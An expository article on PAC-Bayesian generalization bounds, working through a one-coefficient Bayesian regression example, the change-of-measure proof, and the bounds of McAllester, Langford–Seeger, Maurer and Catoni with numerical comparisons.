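# PAC-Bayesian risk bounds for Bayesian regression and Catoni's refinements of them

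## What the bound says, and the regression used as an example

PAC-Bayesian bounds are inequalities in statistical learning theory that limit a predictor's error on new data. They apply to predictors that an analyst draws at random from a probability distribution, which may depend on the training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work and denotes guarantees that hold with a stated probability. "Bayesian" refers to the bound's prior and posterior distributions, although neither has to come from Bayesian statistics. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published the first analysis of this kind in 1997, David McAllester followed with the first PAC-Bayesian bounds in 1998, and most of the work since then has concerned classification. The French mathematician Olivier Catoni later tightened the bounds for losses between 0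 and 1. He separately developed a truncation method for heavy-tailed data, in which very large values are far more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Bayesian regression, which predicts a number rather than a class, fits the theory less easily because its usual measure of error has no upper limit.

### Risk, prior and posterior

A predictor f takes an input x and returns a guess f(x) for an output y. A loss function measures the error. In classification the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; in regression it is most often squared error, (y − f(x))². The risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a new data point. We can't compute it in practice because the data distribution is unknown. We can compute the empirical risk r(f), which is the average loss of f on the n training points. A risk bound relates R(f) to r(f).

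When an analyst chooses a predictor f before seeing the data, r(f) is an unbiased estimate of R(f). But an analyst who searches many predictors for a low r will tend to find one whose r is low partly by luck, so a valid bound has to account for the search.

PAC-Bayesian bounds calculate their complexity penalty by comparing two distributions over predictors. The analyst fixes the prior π without looking at the data used in the bound, and can choose any distribution as the posterior ρ after seeing those data. Bayes' rule gives one such posterior, but, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, Bayesian inference need not connect the two. Predicting with ρ means drawing a predictor from it at random for each new point. The averaged risk R(ρ) is the risk averaged over these draws, and r(ρ) is the empirical risk averaged in the same way. Most of the inequalities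 bound R(ρ), so a user who prefers to predict with the posterior mean needs a further argument to bound its risk.

The charge itself is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(ρ‖π) = the average, over f drawn from ρ, of ln[ρ(f)/π(f)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) is zero when ρ equals π, positive otherwise, and infinite when ρ gives probability to predictors that π rules out. In *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), Seldin interprets it as the amount of selection the analyst has actually made from the data, and compares it to a restaurant where customers pay on the way out for the dishes they took. Older bounds, which depend on the richness of the whole class of predictors, are more like a buffet with a charge at the door.

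### The general inequality

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, use a general form of the bound that they take from earlier work by Pierre Alquier and co-authors. Fix a prior π, a positive number λ and a number δ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every posterior ρ satisfies

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (1/λ) × [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ].

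In words, the averaged risk is at most the averaged training error plus a penalty. The penalty has a part for selection, a part for the confidence level and a remainder, Ψ, which is

Ψ = ln of the average of exp(λ(R(f) − r(f))), over f drawn from π and over training sets of size n.

This exponential-moment term measures how far the training error tends to fall below the risk for predictors drawn from the prior, and the exponential weights large shortfalls heavily. The term contains the unknown risk R, so it can't be calculated from the data alone, and a usable bound needs a computable upper limit on Ψ. A larger λ shrinks the selection and confidence terms, but Ψ/λ never falls as λ rises and usually grows.

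The confidence parameter δ limits the probability, over random draws of the training sample, that the inequality fails. Seeger (2002) describes it this way in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*. If δ is 0.05 and many analysts each collect their own sample of size n, then in the long run at most one in twenty of them will have a sample for which the inequality fails, although for any given sample it either holds or does not.

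With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all posteriors at once. This is useful in practice because an analyst may try a thousand candidates on the same data and report the one with the smallest right-hand side, without correcting for having looked at the others. For a given λ, the Gibbs posterior minimizes the right-hand side. The analyst must fix λ before seeing the data, however, unless the bound accounts for the choice.

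The theorem requires the training points to be independent and to come from the same distribution as future points. This excludes a time series in which each value depends on the previous one, and a predictor fitted on one population and used on another. In the inequality as written, any further restriction on the form of the distribution enters through Ψ.

### A regression with one coefficient

A small example gives these quantities definite values. The model is

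y = wx + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and known variance 0.25. There are n = 400 training points, with Σx² = 400, Σxy = 200 and Σy² = 200. Each value of w is one predictor, f(x) = wx, so a distribution over predictors is just a distribution over w. The prior is N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

The training error of a given w follows from the three sums:

r(w) = (Σy² − 2wΣxy + w²Σx²)/n = (200 − 400w + 400w²)/400 = 0.25 + (w − 0.5)².

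Least squares would choose w = 0.5, with a training error of 0.25.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the likelihood, the probability density of the observed outputs for a given w. Up to constants, the prior is exp(−w²/2) and the likelihood is exp(−Σ(y − wx)²/(2 × 0.25)). The logarithm of their product is therefore

−w²/2 − 2(200 − 400w + 400w²) = −½(1601w² − 1600w) − 400.

Completing the square turns this into −(1601/2)(w − 800/1601)² plus a constant, which is the log density of a Gaussian. The posterior has mean m = 800/1601 = 0.4997 and variance s² = 1/1601 = 0.000625, so its standard deviation is about 0.025. The prior shifts the mean from the least-squares value by only 0.0003.

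The averaged training error is the average of 0.25 + (w − 0.5)² over this posterior. The average of a squared distance from 0.5 equals the squared distance of the mean plus the variance, so

r(ρ) = 0.25 + (0.4997 − 0.5)² + 0.000625 = 0.2506.

Drawing w at random, instead of using the best-fitting value, costs 0.0006 in training error.

The KL divergence between two Gaussians has a closed form. For ρ = N(m, s²) and π = N(0, τ²), the log ratio of the densities at w is

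½ ln(τ²/s²) − (w − m)²/(2s²) + w²/(2τ²).

Under ρ the average of (w − m)² is s² and the average of w² is m² + s², which gives

KL(ρ‖π) = m²/(2τ²) + ½[s²/τ² + ln(τ²/s²) − 1].

Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, states the same formula for any number of coefficients. With τ² = 1, m² = 0.2497, s² = 0.000625 and ln(1/s²) = ln 1601 = 7.3784, it becomes

KL(ρ‖π) = 0.1248 + ½(0.0006 + 7.3784 − 1) = 0.1248 + 3.1895 = 3.314.

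Almost all of this comes from the logarithm. The data narrowed the distribution of w by a factor of 40, from a standard deviation of 1 to one of 0.025, and ln 40 is 3.689. Moving the centre from 0 to 0.4997 added only 0.125.

At δ = 0.05 the confidence part is ln 20 = 2.996, so the selection and confidence parts total 6.310. With λ = 400, for example, they add 6.310/400 = 0.0158 to the training error, and the inequality becomes R(ρ) ≤ 0.2664 + Ψ/400, where Ψ is the only quantity on the right-hand side that still has no numerical value.

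### The guarantee and the credible interval

The same posterior also gives a 95% credible interval for w of 0.4997 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or roughly 0.451 to 0.549. With the data held fixed, w lies in this range with probability 95%. That probability depends on the model, and it is exactly right if w was drawn from N(0,1) and the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.25. The PAC-Bayesian inequality treats the training data as random and bounds the averaged risk. It does not give a range for w or require a true w to exist.

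The bound also does not require the prior to be true. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, calls the guarantee "independent of any truth of the prior" and assumes no relation between the prior and the distribution of the data. A poor prior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. If the prior were centred at 5 instead of 0, with the same variance, the posterior mean would move only to 0.5028, but the KL divergence would rise from 3.314 to 13.30. With λ = 400, this would add 0.025 to the penalty, apart from any change in Ψ.

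A wrong likelihood does more harm to the credible interval. Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, call a credible set well calibrated if, in large samples, it contains the best-fitting parameter value with its stated probability. They explain that this generally fails when the model is wrong, because the width of the posterior depends only on the curvature of the log-likelihood, whereas the scatter of the estimate from sample to sample also depends on how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies. The width and the scatter are sure to agree only when the model is correct.

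In the running example, suppose that x is standard Gaussian and that the noise at x actually has variance 0.25x², so that it is larger for extreme inputs. The noise variance still averages 0.25, and the three sums could easily have the same values as before, which would give the same posterior. But the variance of the least-squares estimate across samples is now 0.25 × E[x⁴]/400 = 0.75/400 = 0.0019, three times the posterior variance. A nominal 95% interval then contains the right w only about 74% of the time. This is a mild case; according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the coverage of credible sets under a wrong model could be arbitrarily far from the nominal level. The general PAC-Bayesian inequality still applies to such data, because the pairs (x, y) are independent draws from one distribution.

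Seeger uses the Bayesian assumptions, that the model represents what the analyst believes about the data, to construct the predictor. The guarantee on its error then comes from the PAC assumptions, that the sample is drawn independently from a completely unknown distribution. Seeger grants that analyses based on the model being correct often give estimates close to the error seen on test data, but they cannot guarantee an upper limit on that error, since the data may not meet their assumptions.

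### Why squared error is harder than classification

The loss determines how much of this freedom from assumptions remains. When the loss is always 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded variables, gives Ψ ≤ λ²/(8n) for every data distribution and every prior. Alquier shows that the limit is λ²C²/(8n) for a loss between 0 and C. With C = 1, n = 400 and λ = 100, the term Ψ/λ adds at most about 0.031 to the bound. The analyst can calculate the whole right-hand side without knowing anything about the distribution except that the points are drawn independently from it.

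Squared error has no such maximum; *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists it among the standard unbounded losses. Rare events can therefore dominate the risk without appearing in the sample. Suppose that one data point in a thousand, at random, carries an extra error of plus or minus 100. These points add 10,000/1000 = 10 to the risk of every w, so even the best line has a risk of about 10.25. Yet a sample of 400 contains none of them with probability 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%, and the analyst would then see ordinary data and a training error near 0.25. In classification, an event this rare could add no more than 0.001 to the risk. The extra error could just as well be 1,000 or a million, so no finite bound that uses only the training data can hold with high confidence for every distribution.

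The prior can also make Ψ infinite. N(0,1) gives some probability to arbitrarily large values of w, and the risk of w grows with the square of its distance from the best value. Ψ averages an exponential of λ(R − r) over the prior, so it is infinite when that exponential grows faster than the prior density shrinks. If the inputs and outputs have known limits and the analyst also restricts w to a finite range, squared error has a maximum and the bounded theory applies.

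To get a number for the running example, an analyst must therefore change the loss, for instance by capping it, or assume something about the data. According to Guo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders*, the usual assumption is that the loss has light tails, so that very large values are extremely rare and Ψ stays bounded. The guarantee then still holds whether or not the prior is true, but it depends on an assumption about the data that 400 points may not be enough to check.

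## How the inequality is proved, and the first bounds for classification

The proof of the general inequality takes about a page. It replaces the average over ρ, which the analyst picks after seeing the data, with an average over the prior, and this adds a KL divergence term to the bound.

### The change of measure

Let h be any function that assigns a number to each predictor. Then every distribution ρ satisfies

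average of h under ρ ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(average of exp(h) under π).

This change-of-measure inequality is named after Donsker and Varadhan, who proved the general case in 1976. Alquier traces the version for finite sets to an exercise in a 1959 textbook by Kullback.

To prove it, write Z for the average of exp(h) under π, and define a tilted distribution π_h(f) = π(f) exp(h(f))/Z, which favours predictors with a large h. The log ratio of ρ to π_h is ln[ρ(f)/π(f)] − h(f) + ln Z. Averaging it over ρ gives

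KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − (average of h under ρ) + ln Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, and rearranging gives the inequality. Equality holds exactly when ρ = π_h. Setting h = −λr turns π_h into the Gibbs posterior, which therefore minimizes the bound for a given λ.

For example, suppose there are two predictors, each with prior probability ½, and h is 0 for one and 2 for the other. The average of exp(h) under the prior is (1 + 7.389)/2 = 4.195, and its logarithm is 1.434. If ρ puts all its weight on the predictor with h = 2, the left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is ln 2 + 1.434 = 2.127. If ρ gives that predictor a probability of 0.881, as the tilted distribution does, both sides equal 1.762.

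McAllester originally proved the same inequality with a longer argument, maximizing the average of h subject to a constraint on the prior average. Seeger used the tilted distribution instead.

For the PAC-Bayesian bound, take h(f) = λ(R(f) − r(f)). The inequality becomes

λ[R(ρ) − r(ρ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln M,

where M is the average of exp(λ(R(f) − r(f))) over predictors drawn from the prior. No probability has entered yet. The statement is true for every training sample and every ρ, including a ρ chosen by searching through that very sample.

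### Markov's inequality and the order of the averages

M changes from sample to sample because r does. Its mean over training samples is exp(Ψ), by the definition of Ψ. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random quantity can be far above its mean: it reaches 1/δ times the mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

ln M ≤ Ψ + ln(1/δ).

Substituting this into the previous inequality and dividing by λ gives the general bound.

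The bound can fail only if M is too large. Since M does not depend on ρ, the bound holds for every posterior at once on any sample where M is small enough. But M depends on λ, so the guarantee does not extend to a λ chosen after seeing the data.

The union bound is an older way to account for the search over a finite set of N predictors. It divides the failure probability δ equally among them, which puts ln(N/δ) in the penalty. The PAC-Bayesian bound gives the same term if the prior is uniform and ρ puts all its weight on one predictor, since the KL divergence is then ln N. Unlike the union bound over single predictors, the PAC-Bayesian bound also works when the set is continuous, as in the regression with coefficient w.

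The remaining step is to bound Ψ, which requires the prior π to be independent of the data. Exp(Ψ) is an average over training samples of an average over predictors drawn from π. Because π does not depend on the sample, Tonelli's theorem lets us first average over samples for a fixed predictor f, and then average over π. For fixed f, the exponential is a product of n independent factors, one per data point. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds each factor by exp(λ²/(8n²)). Their product is at most exp(λ²/(8n)) for every f, so Ψ ≤ λ²/(8n).

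If the prior depended on the sample, f would no longer be fixed while the sample varied, and Hoeffding's inequality would not apply. Suppose a thousand classifiers assign labels by coin flips, unrelated to the truth and to each other, so that each has a risk of 0.5. With n = 100, the lowest training error among them will typically be about 0.34. An analyst who used the distribution concentrated on this best classifier as both prior and posterior would have a KL divergence of zero and, with λ = 49 and δ = 0.05, a "bound" of 0.34 + 0.12 = 0.46. This is below the true risk, as it would be in more than 99% of samples. A uniform prior over the thousand classifiers gives the same posterior a KL divergence of ln 1000 = 6.91. With λ = 89, the result is 0.56, which is a valid bound.

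### From Shawe-Taylor and Williamson to McAllester

The theory began with David MacKay's conjecture that a Bayesian classifier's evidence, the probability it assigns to the observed data after averaging over its prior, is related to how well it predicts new data. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) established the first formal link. In *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Shawe-Taylor describes the result as a bound that depends on the volume of a sphere inside the version space, the set of classifiers that make no error on the training data. A large sphere means that many nearby classifiers fit the data equally well. But the bound also depends on the dimension of the space.

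McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, allowed an arbitrary prior. For a countable set of predictors, meaning one that can be written as a list, the simplest result is that with probability at least 1 − δ every f satisfies

R(f) ≤ r(f) + √{[ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)}.

The proof uses a union bound that assigns each predictor f a failure probability of δπ(f), so predictors that the analyst thought more likely beforehand have smaller penalties. The bound is useless for a continuous class, where each predictor has prior probability zero and the penalty is infinite. Another theorem in the 1998 paper covers a predictor drawn at random from a subset U of the class, in proportion to the prior. The KL divergence of that distribution from the prior is ln(1/π(U)), which is finite even if U is a small interval of a continuous parameter.

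In 1999 McAllester extended the result from such subsets to any posterior, in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*. The 2003 journal version gives the bound as

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √{[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2]/(2n − 1)}.

The bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ρ at once. The proof uses the change of measure with h(f) = (2n − 1)(R(f) − r(f))². For a fixed f, the probability that the gap between R and r exceeds x is at most 2 exp(−2nx²), and integrating this tail bound shows that the mean of exp(h) is at most 4n. The logarithm of 4n is ln n + ln 4, which McAllester rounds up to ln n + 2. The 1999 version reached a similar formula less directly, by averaging a square root over ρ. McAllester credits Robert Schapire with the idea of using the squared gap from the start.

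Spreading ρ out can reduce the KL divergence even when the class is countable. If a million classifiers have equal prior probability, a posterior concentrated on one of them has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 1,000,000 = 13.8. If a thousand of them fit the data equally well, a posterior spread evenly over them has a divergence of only ln 1000 = 6.9. In *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, Langford, Seeger and Megiddo applied this to classifiers that vote. They write that, before 1998, the available theory suggested that averaging was a mistake because it made the final predictor longer to describe. In their bound, a uniform vote over half of a finite class has a KL divergence of ln 2, however large the class is.

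McAllester's bound also contains no λ. To see what this is worth, take a classification problem with n = 1000, r(ρ) = 0.10, KL(ρ‖π) = 20 and δ = 0.05. With a fixed weight, the bound is

0.10 + λ/8000 + (20 + 2.996)/λ.

This equals 0.342 for λ = 100 and 0.207 for the best value, λ = 429, but the analyst would have had to guess the KL divergence to choose that value. McAllester's formula requires no guess and gives 0.10 + √(31.90/1999) = 0.226. Avoiding the choice of λ adds ln n + 2 to the numerator.

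### The Bernoulli KL divergence

Since the change of measure works for any h, we can also compare r and R by some other function than their difference or its square. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) gives the general theorem, following work by Bégin and co-authors. For any convex function Δ of the two errors,

Δ(r(ρ), R(ρ)) ≤ (1/n)[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln E],

where E is the average of exp(nΔ(r(f), R(f))) over predictors from the prior and over training samples. The only new step in the proof is Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the value at the average is at most the average of the values. A good choice of Δ is one that grows quickly as R moves away from r but still has a small E.

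John Langford and Matthias Seeger found such a choice for classification in a 2001 technical report. With a loss of 0 or 1, each training point is like the toss of a coin that comes up "error" with probability R(f). They compared the errors through the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, the distributions of single coin tosses, with probabilities q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

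In the form that Seeger gives, their bound is

kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln((n + 1)/δ)]/n.

The lower-case kl compares two error rates, while KL(ρ‖π) compares two distributions over predictors.

This choice has an unusual property: the unknown risk cancels out of E. For a fixed f, the number of training errors k has a binomial distribution, with probability C(n,k) R^k (1 − R)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. When k errors occur, r = k/n, and exp(n kl(k/n‖R)) equals (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) divided by R^k (1 − R)^(n−k). Multiplying the two and adding over k gives

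E = Σ C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), for k from 0 to n.

Each term is the probability of exactly k heads in n tosses of a coin with bias k/n, so it is at most 1. There are n + 1 terms, so E ≤ n + 1. Seeger notes that for classification this can be considerably tighter than McAllester's use of Hoeffding's inequality. But because the argument relies on counting errors, it needs a loss that is always 0 or 1, whereas McAllester's also allows values in between.

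### Maurer's constant and the extension to other losses

Andreas Maurer improved the bound in two ways in 2004. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer estimates the sum E more carefully, using Stirling's formula for factorials, and shows that E ≤ 2√n for n ≥ 8. The bound then becomes

kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

At n = 1000 this replaces ln 1001 = 6.91 with ln 63.2 = 4.15. Maurer calls the improvement "not spectacular" but notes that it is larger when expressed as confidence. If an earlier version of the bound, with ln(2n) in the numerator, failed with probability at most 1/100 at n = 10,000, the same numerical bound now fails with probability below 1/10,000.

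Estimating the sum more tightly would improve the bound little, because Maurer proves that E is at least √n for a 0–1 loss whose risk is strictly between 0 and 1. A proof that removes the √n altogether would therefore need a different approach. Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step. Other bounds, including earlier work by Catoni, depend less on n or not at all, but they multiply the KL divergence by a constant above 1. This tradeoff is unfavourable when the KL divergence grows faster than ln n, which Maurer considers the usual case in machine learning.

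The other improvement, which regression needs, is Maurer's proof that the same inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1. The proof replaces each loss, say 0.3, with a random loss that is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This keeps the mean the same but spreads the values out as far as possible. Because exp(n kl(r‖R)) is convex in the n losses, its average cannot fall when they are spread out in this way. The 0–1 loss is therefore the worst case, so the limit 2√n holds for every loss between 0 and 1.

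An analyst can thus cap squared error at B, divide it by B and use the bound without further assumptions about the distribution. The theorem does not cover uncapped squared error, and in 2002 Seeger listed extending it to that case as an open problem.

### Inverting the bound

The Bernoulli form bounds kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) by a quantity ε. The resulting upper bound on R(ρ) is the largest p for which kl(r(ρ)‖p) ≤ ε. This p has no explicit formula. *Optimal PAC-Bayesian Posteriors for Stochastic Classifiers* (2019) computes it with a numerical root finder, and bisection also works because kl(r(ρ)‖p) increases from 0 to infinity as p goes from r(ρ) to 1.

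In the example with n = 1000, Maurer's version gives

ε = [20 + ln(63.25/0.05)]/1000 = (20 + 7.143)/1000 = 0.02714.

We need the p above 0.10 at which kl(0.10‖p) = 0.02714. The divergence is 0.0109 at p = 0.15 and 0.0367 at p = 0.20, so p lies between these values. Bisection gives 0.0223 at 0.175 and 0.0292 at 0.1875, which narrows the range to between those two points. Further bisection gives p = 0.1839, so the bound on the averaged risk is about 18.4%.

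Instead of searching, the analyst could use Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², which leads to

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √(ε/2) = 0.10 + 0.1165 = 0.2165.

McAllester's original constants gave a bound of 0.226, so the better constant accounts for about 0.010 of the improvement and the inversion for about 0.033. With Langford and Seeger's ln(n + 1), inversion gives 0.189. In this example, the method of solving for the risk matters more than the choice between the two constants.

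The gain from inversion depends on the variance of the loss. When p increases, kl(q‖p) grows at the rate

(p − q)/[p(1 − p)].

The denominator is the variance of a 0–1 loss with mean p, which is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼. Putting ¼ in the denominator for every p and integrating gives 2(p − q)², so the square-root bound uses the largest possible variance for every classifier. Langford, in *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, makes the same point about Hoeffding's inequality, which is tight near an error rate of ½ and loose at the low error rates that machine learning aims for. The variance is 0.09 at p = 0.10 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01. At such low error rates, a small training error is much stronger evidence of a small risk than the square-root bound implies.

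With ε kept at 0.02714, the two methods give these limits on the averaged risk:

| Empirical risk | Square-root form | Numerical inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1165 | 0.0268 |
| 0.01 | 0.1265 | 0.0528 |
| 0.10 | 0.2165 | 0.1839 |
| 0.50 | 0.6165 | 0.6149 |

When the empirical risk is zero, kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), and the bound has the exact solution p = 1 − exp(−ε), which is slightly less than ε. The penalty then shrinks like 1/n, apart from logarithms and any growth in the KL divergence, while the square-root penalty shrinks like 1/√n. When the empirical risk is one half, inverting kl gives almost no improvement over the square-root bound.

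A formula can capture part of the gain. Replacing the variance in the growth rate by the larger number p gives kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), and solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + ε + √(ε² + 2ε r(ρ)).

In the example this gives 0.206, which is between the square-root and inverted values. Such formulas are convenient for minimizing the bound itself. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on three such objectives, all derived by relaxing the Bernoulli bound.

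Early experiments suggested that the bounds could be informative on real data. Langford and Caruana (2001) added noise to the parameters of neural networks according to how sensitive the network was to each one, and obtained bounds about ten times better than the best bounds for networks without noise. Seeger tested the Bernoulli form on Gaussian process classifiers, which place a prior directly on functions, using 5,000 handwritten digits for training. The test error was around 0.02 and the bound was between about 0.06 and 0.08. For support vector machines, another kind of classifier, a bound based on how few training points determine the classifier gave 0.25 when the test error was 0.005. An older PAC-Bayesian bound based on margins gave 16.28, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The Bernoulli bound was still more than three times the test error, and Seeger recommended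 using such bounds as a "safety net" beside a more accurate method of choosing between models, such as cross-validation.

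## Catoni's bound for losses between 0 and 1

Hoeffding's inequality makes the weighted bound easy to compute, but it treats every loss as if its variance were as large as possible. Comparing error rates through the Bernoulli KL divergence avoids this, but adds the term ln(2√n). Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, derived a bound with neither drawback, on condition that the analyst fixes the weight in advance. For any fixed β > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

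R(ρ) ≤ [1 − exp(−β r(ρ) − c)] / (1 − e^(−β)), where c = [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/n.

Here β = λ/n is the weight per data point, and c is the penalty per data point for selection and confidence. Alquier also uses the name "Catoni's bound" for the Hoeffding form, which comes essentially from a 2003 preprint by Catoni. In comparisons with Maurer's bound, the name normally means the 2007 inequality.

Take again the classification problem with n = 1000, r(ρ) = 0.10, KL(ρ‖π) = 20 and δ = 0.05. The penalty c is 22.996/1000 = 0.0230, and with β = 0.655 the bound is

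[1 − exp(−0.0655 − 0.0230)] / (1 − e^(−0.655)) = 0.0847/0.4806 = 0.176.

The Hoeffding form gave 0.207 at its best weight, and Maurer's inverted bound gave 0.184. But 0.655 is the best β for these data, and an analyst would have had to guess it.

### The exact exponential moment

The proof follows the same steps as the general theorem for a convex comparison function Δ. Only the choice of Δ is new. Consider a fixed predictor f with a 0–1 loss. On one data point, exp(−β × loss) equals e^(−β) with probability R(f) and 1 otherwise, so its mean is 1 − (1 − e^(−β))R(f). The n points are independent, and therefore

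average of exp(−βn r(f)) = [1 − (1 − e^(−β))R(f)]^n.

Hoeffding's inequality would replace this expression with a simpler upper limit. Catoni keeps it and compares the two errors through the function

C_β(r, R) = −ln[1 − (1 − e^(−β))R] − βr.

With this choice, exp(nC_β) is just exp(−βn r) divided by its own mean, so its average is exactly 1 for any R. The quantity E in the general theorem is then 1, and the term ln E vanishes. (For the Bernoulli KL divergence, E was of order √n.) The function C_β is convex, as the theorem requires, so with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior satisfies

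−ln[1 − (1 − e^(−β))R(ρ)] − βr(ρ) ≤ c.

Solving for R(ρ) gives Catoni's bound.

The exact expression can be much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. For a classifier with a risk of 0.10 and β = 0.655, the logarithm of the average of exp(β(R − loss)) is 0.0163 per data point, whereas Hoeffding's upper limit, β²/8, is 0.0536. Earlier versions of Catoni's work used a Bernstein bound, which accounts for the variance but is still an approximation. Catoni found the exact expression simpler and tighter.

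The extension to losses between 0 and 1 takes one more line. The function exp(−βℓ) is convex in the loss ℓ, so between ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1 it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints:

exp(−βℓ) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−β))ℓ.

With β = 1 and ℓ = 0.3, for example, the left side is 0.741 and the right side is 0.810. Averaging the left side over the data gives at most 1 − (1 − e^(−β))R, which is the average for a 0–1 loss with the same mean. The average of exp(nC_β) is then at most 1, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. This is a special case of the convexity argument that Maurer used for the Bernoulli bound.

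Like Maurer's bound, Catoni's therefore covers capped and rescaled squared error. It can be looser than necessary for such losses, because it treats a loss of 0.3 like a loss of 1 that occurs 30% of the time. If every loss were exactly 0.10, the training error would not fluctuate, yet the bound would be the same as for a classifier that misclassifies a tenth of its inputs.

Catoni also drops the assumption that the training points come from the same distribution and assumes only that they are independent. If point i has its own expected loss R_i, the average of exp(−βn r) is at most the product of the n factors 1 − (1 − e^(−β))R_i. Because the logarithm is concave, this product is at most [1 − (1 − e^(−β))R]^n, where R is now the mean of the R_i. The bound then applies to the expected loss averaged over the n training distributions, so it is useful only if future points come from a similar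 mixture.

### The best weight and the inverted Bernoulli bound

Fix a training error r and a candidate risk p above it. As β increases from zero, C_β(r, p) rises to a maximum and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero puts the maximum at

β = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[r/(1 − r)],

which is the difference between the log odds of the two error rates. Substituting this β into C_β gives exactly kl(r‖p).

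Now let p* be the risk at which kl(r‖p*) = c. For every β, C_β(r, p*) is at most c, so p* satisfies Catoni's inequality and Catoni's bound cannot be smaller than p*. At the maximizing β, C_β(r, p*) equals c and the bound is exactly p*. It follows that

minimum over β of Catoni's bound = the largest p with kl(r(ρ)‖p) ≤ c.

This is the inverted Bernoulli bound without the ln(2√n) term. Pascal Germain and co-authors published the identity in 2009. In the example, kl(0.10‖p) reaches 0.0230 at p = 0.1762. The β of 0.655 used above is the difference between the log odds of 0.1762 and 0.10, which are −1.542 and −2.197.

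Because kl(r‖p) ≥ C_β(r, p) for every β, Maurer's inequality implies Catoni's for all β at once, with ln(2√n) added to the KL divergence. Catoni's own inequality does not have this extra term, but it holds for only one β at a time. For a fixed β, Catoni's bound increases with βn r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π), so the Gibbs posterior with λ = βn minimizes it. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) uses the connection between the two bounds to show that a Gibbs posterior also minimizes Maurer's bound.

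Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, explain why the Bernoulli KL divergence appears here. Suppose that the exponential moments of the loss never exceed those of some reference distribution with the same mean p. The best comparison function is then the maximum over t of tq − log E[exp(tx)], where q is the training error and x is drawn from the reference distribution. If that distribution is Bernoulli, the maximum is kl(q‖p). Hoeffding's inequality in effect replaces the Bernoulli distribution with a Gaussian of variance ¼, for which the same formula gives 2(p − q)², and this leads to the looser square-root bound.

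### Why the data cannot choose β

For each β, Catoni's bound fails for some posterior on a set of training samples that has probability at most δ and depends on β. If an analyst tries many values of β and reports the smallest bound, that bound can fail on any sample in at least one of these sets, and their combined probability may exceed δ. The figure of 0.176 is therefore a guarantee only if β = 0.655 was chosen beforehand. Hellström and Guedj stress that the version minimized over β, which some researchers call "optimistic", has not been proven valid.

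The minimization is valid for a single predictor chosen before seeing the data. The β needed in the proof then depends on R(f), n and δ. R(f) is unknown but does not vary from sample to sample, so the proof can use this β without a correction. In Catoni's example, with n = 1000, δ = 0.01 and a training error of 0.20, the upper bound on the risk is 0.2402, attained at λ = 234. When the posterior depends on the data, r(ρ) and KL(ρ‖π) both change from sample to sample, so this argument no longer holds.

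Langford asked in 2002 whether the logarithmic term could be removed for posteriors as well. Hellström and Guedj still describe it as an open question whether a constant could replace it. They do offer a different term, which replaces 2√n with

(π²/3) × (1 + the smaller of n r(ρ) and KL(ρ‖π))²,

where π is the number 3.14159, not the prior. If the training error is zero, its logarithm is 1.19, compared with 4.15 for ln(2√n) at n = 1000. In the running case the smaller quantity is the KL divergence of 20, and the logarithm is 7.28, so Maurer's term is better.

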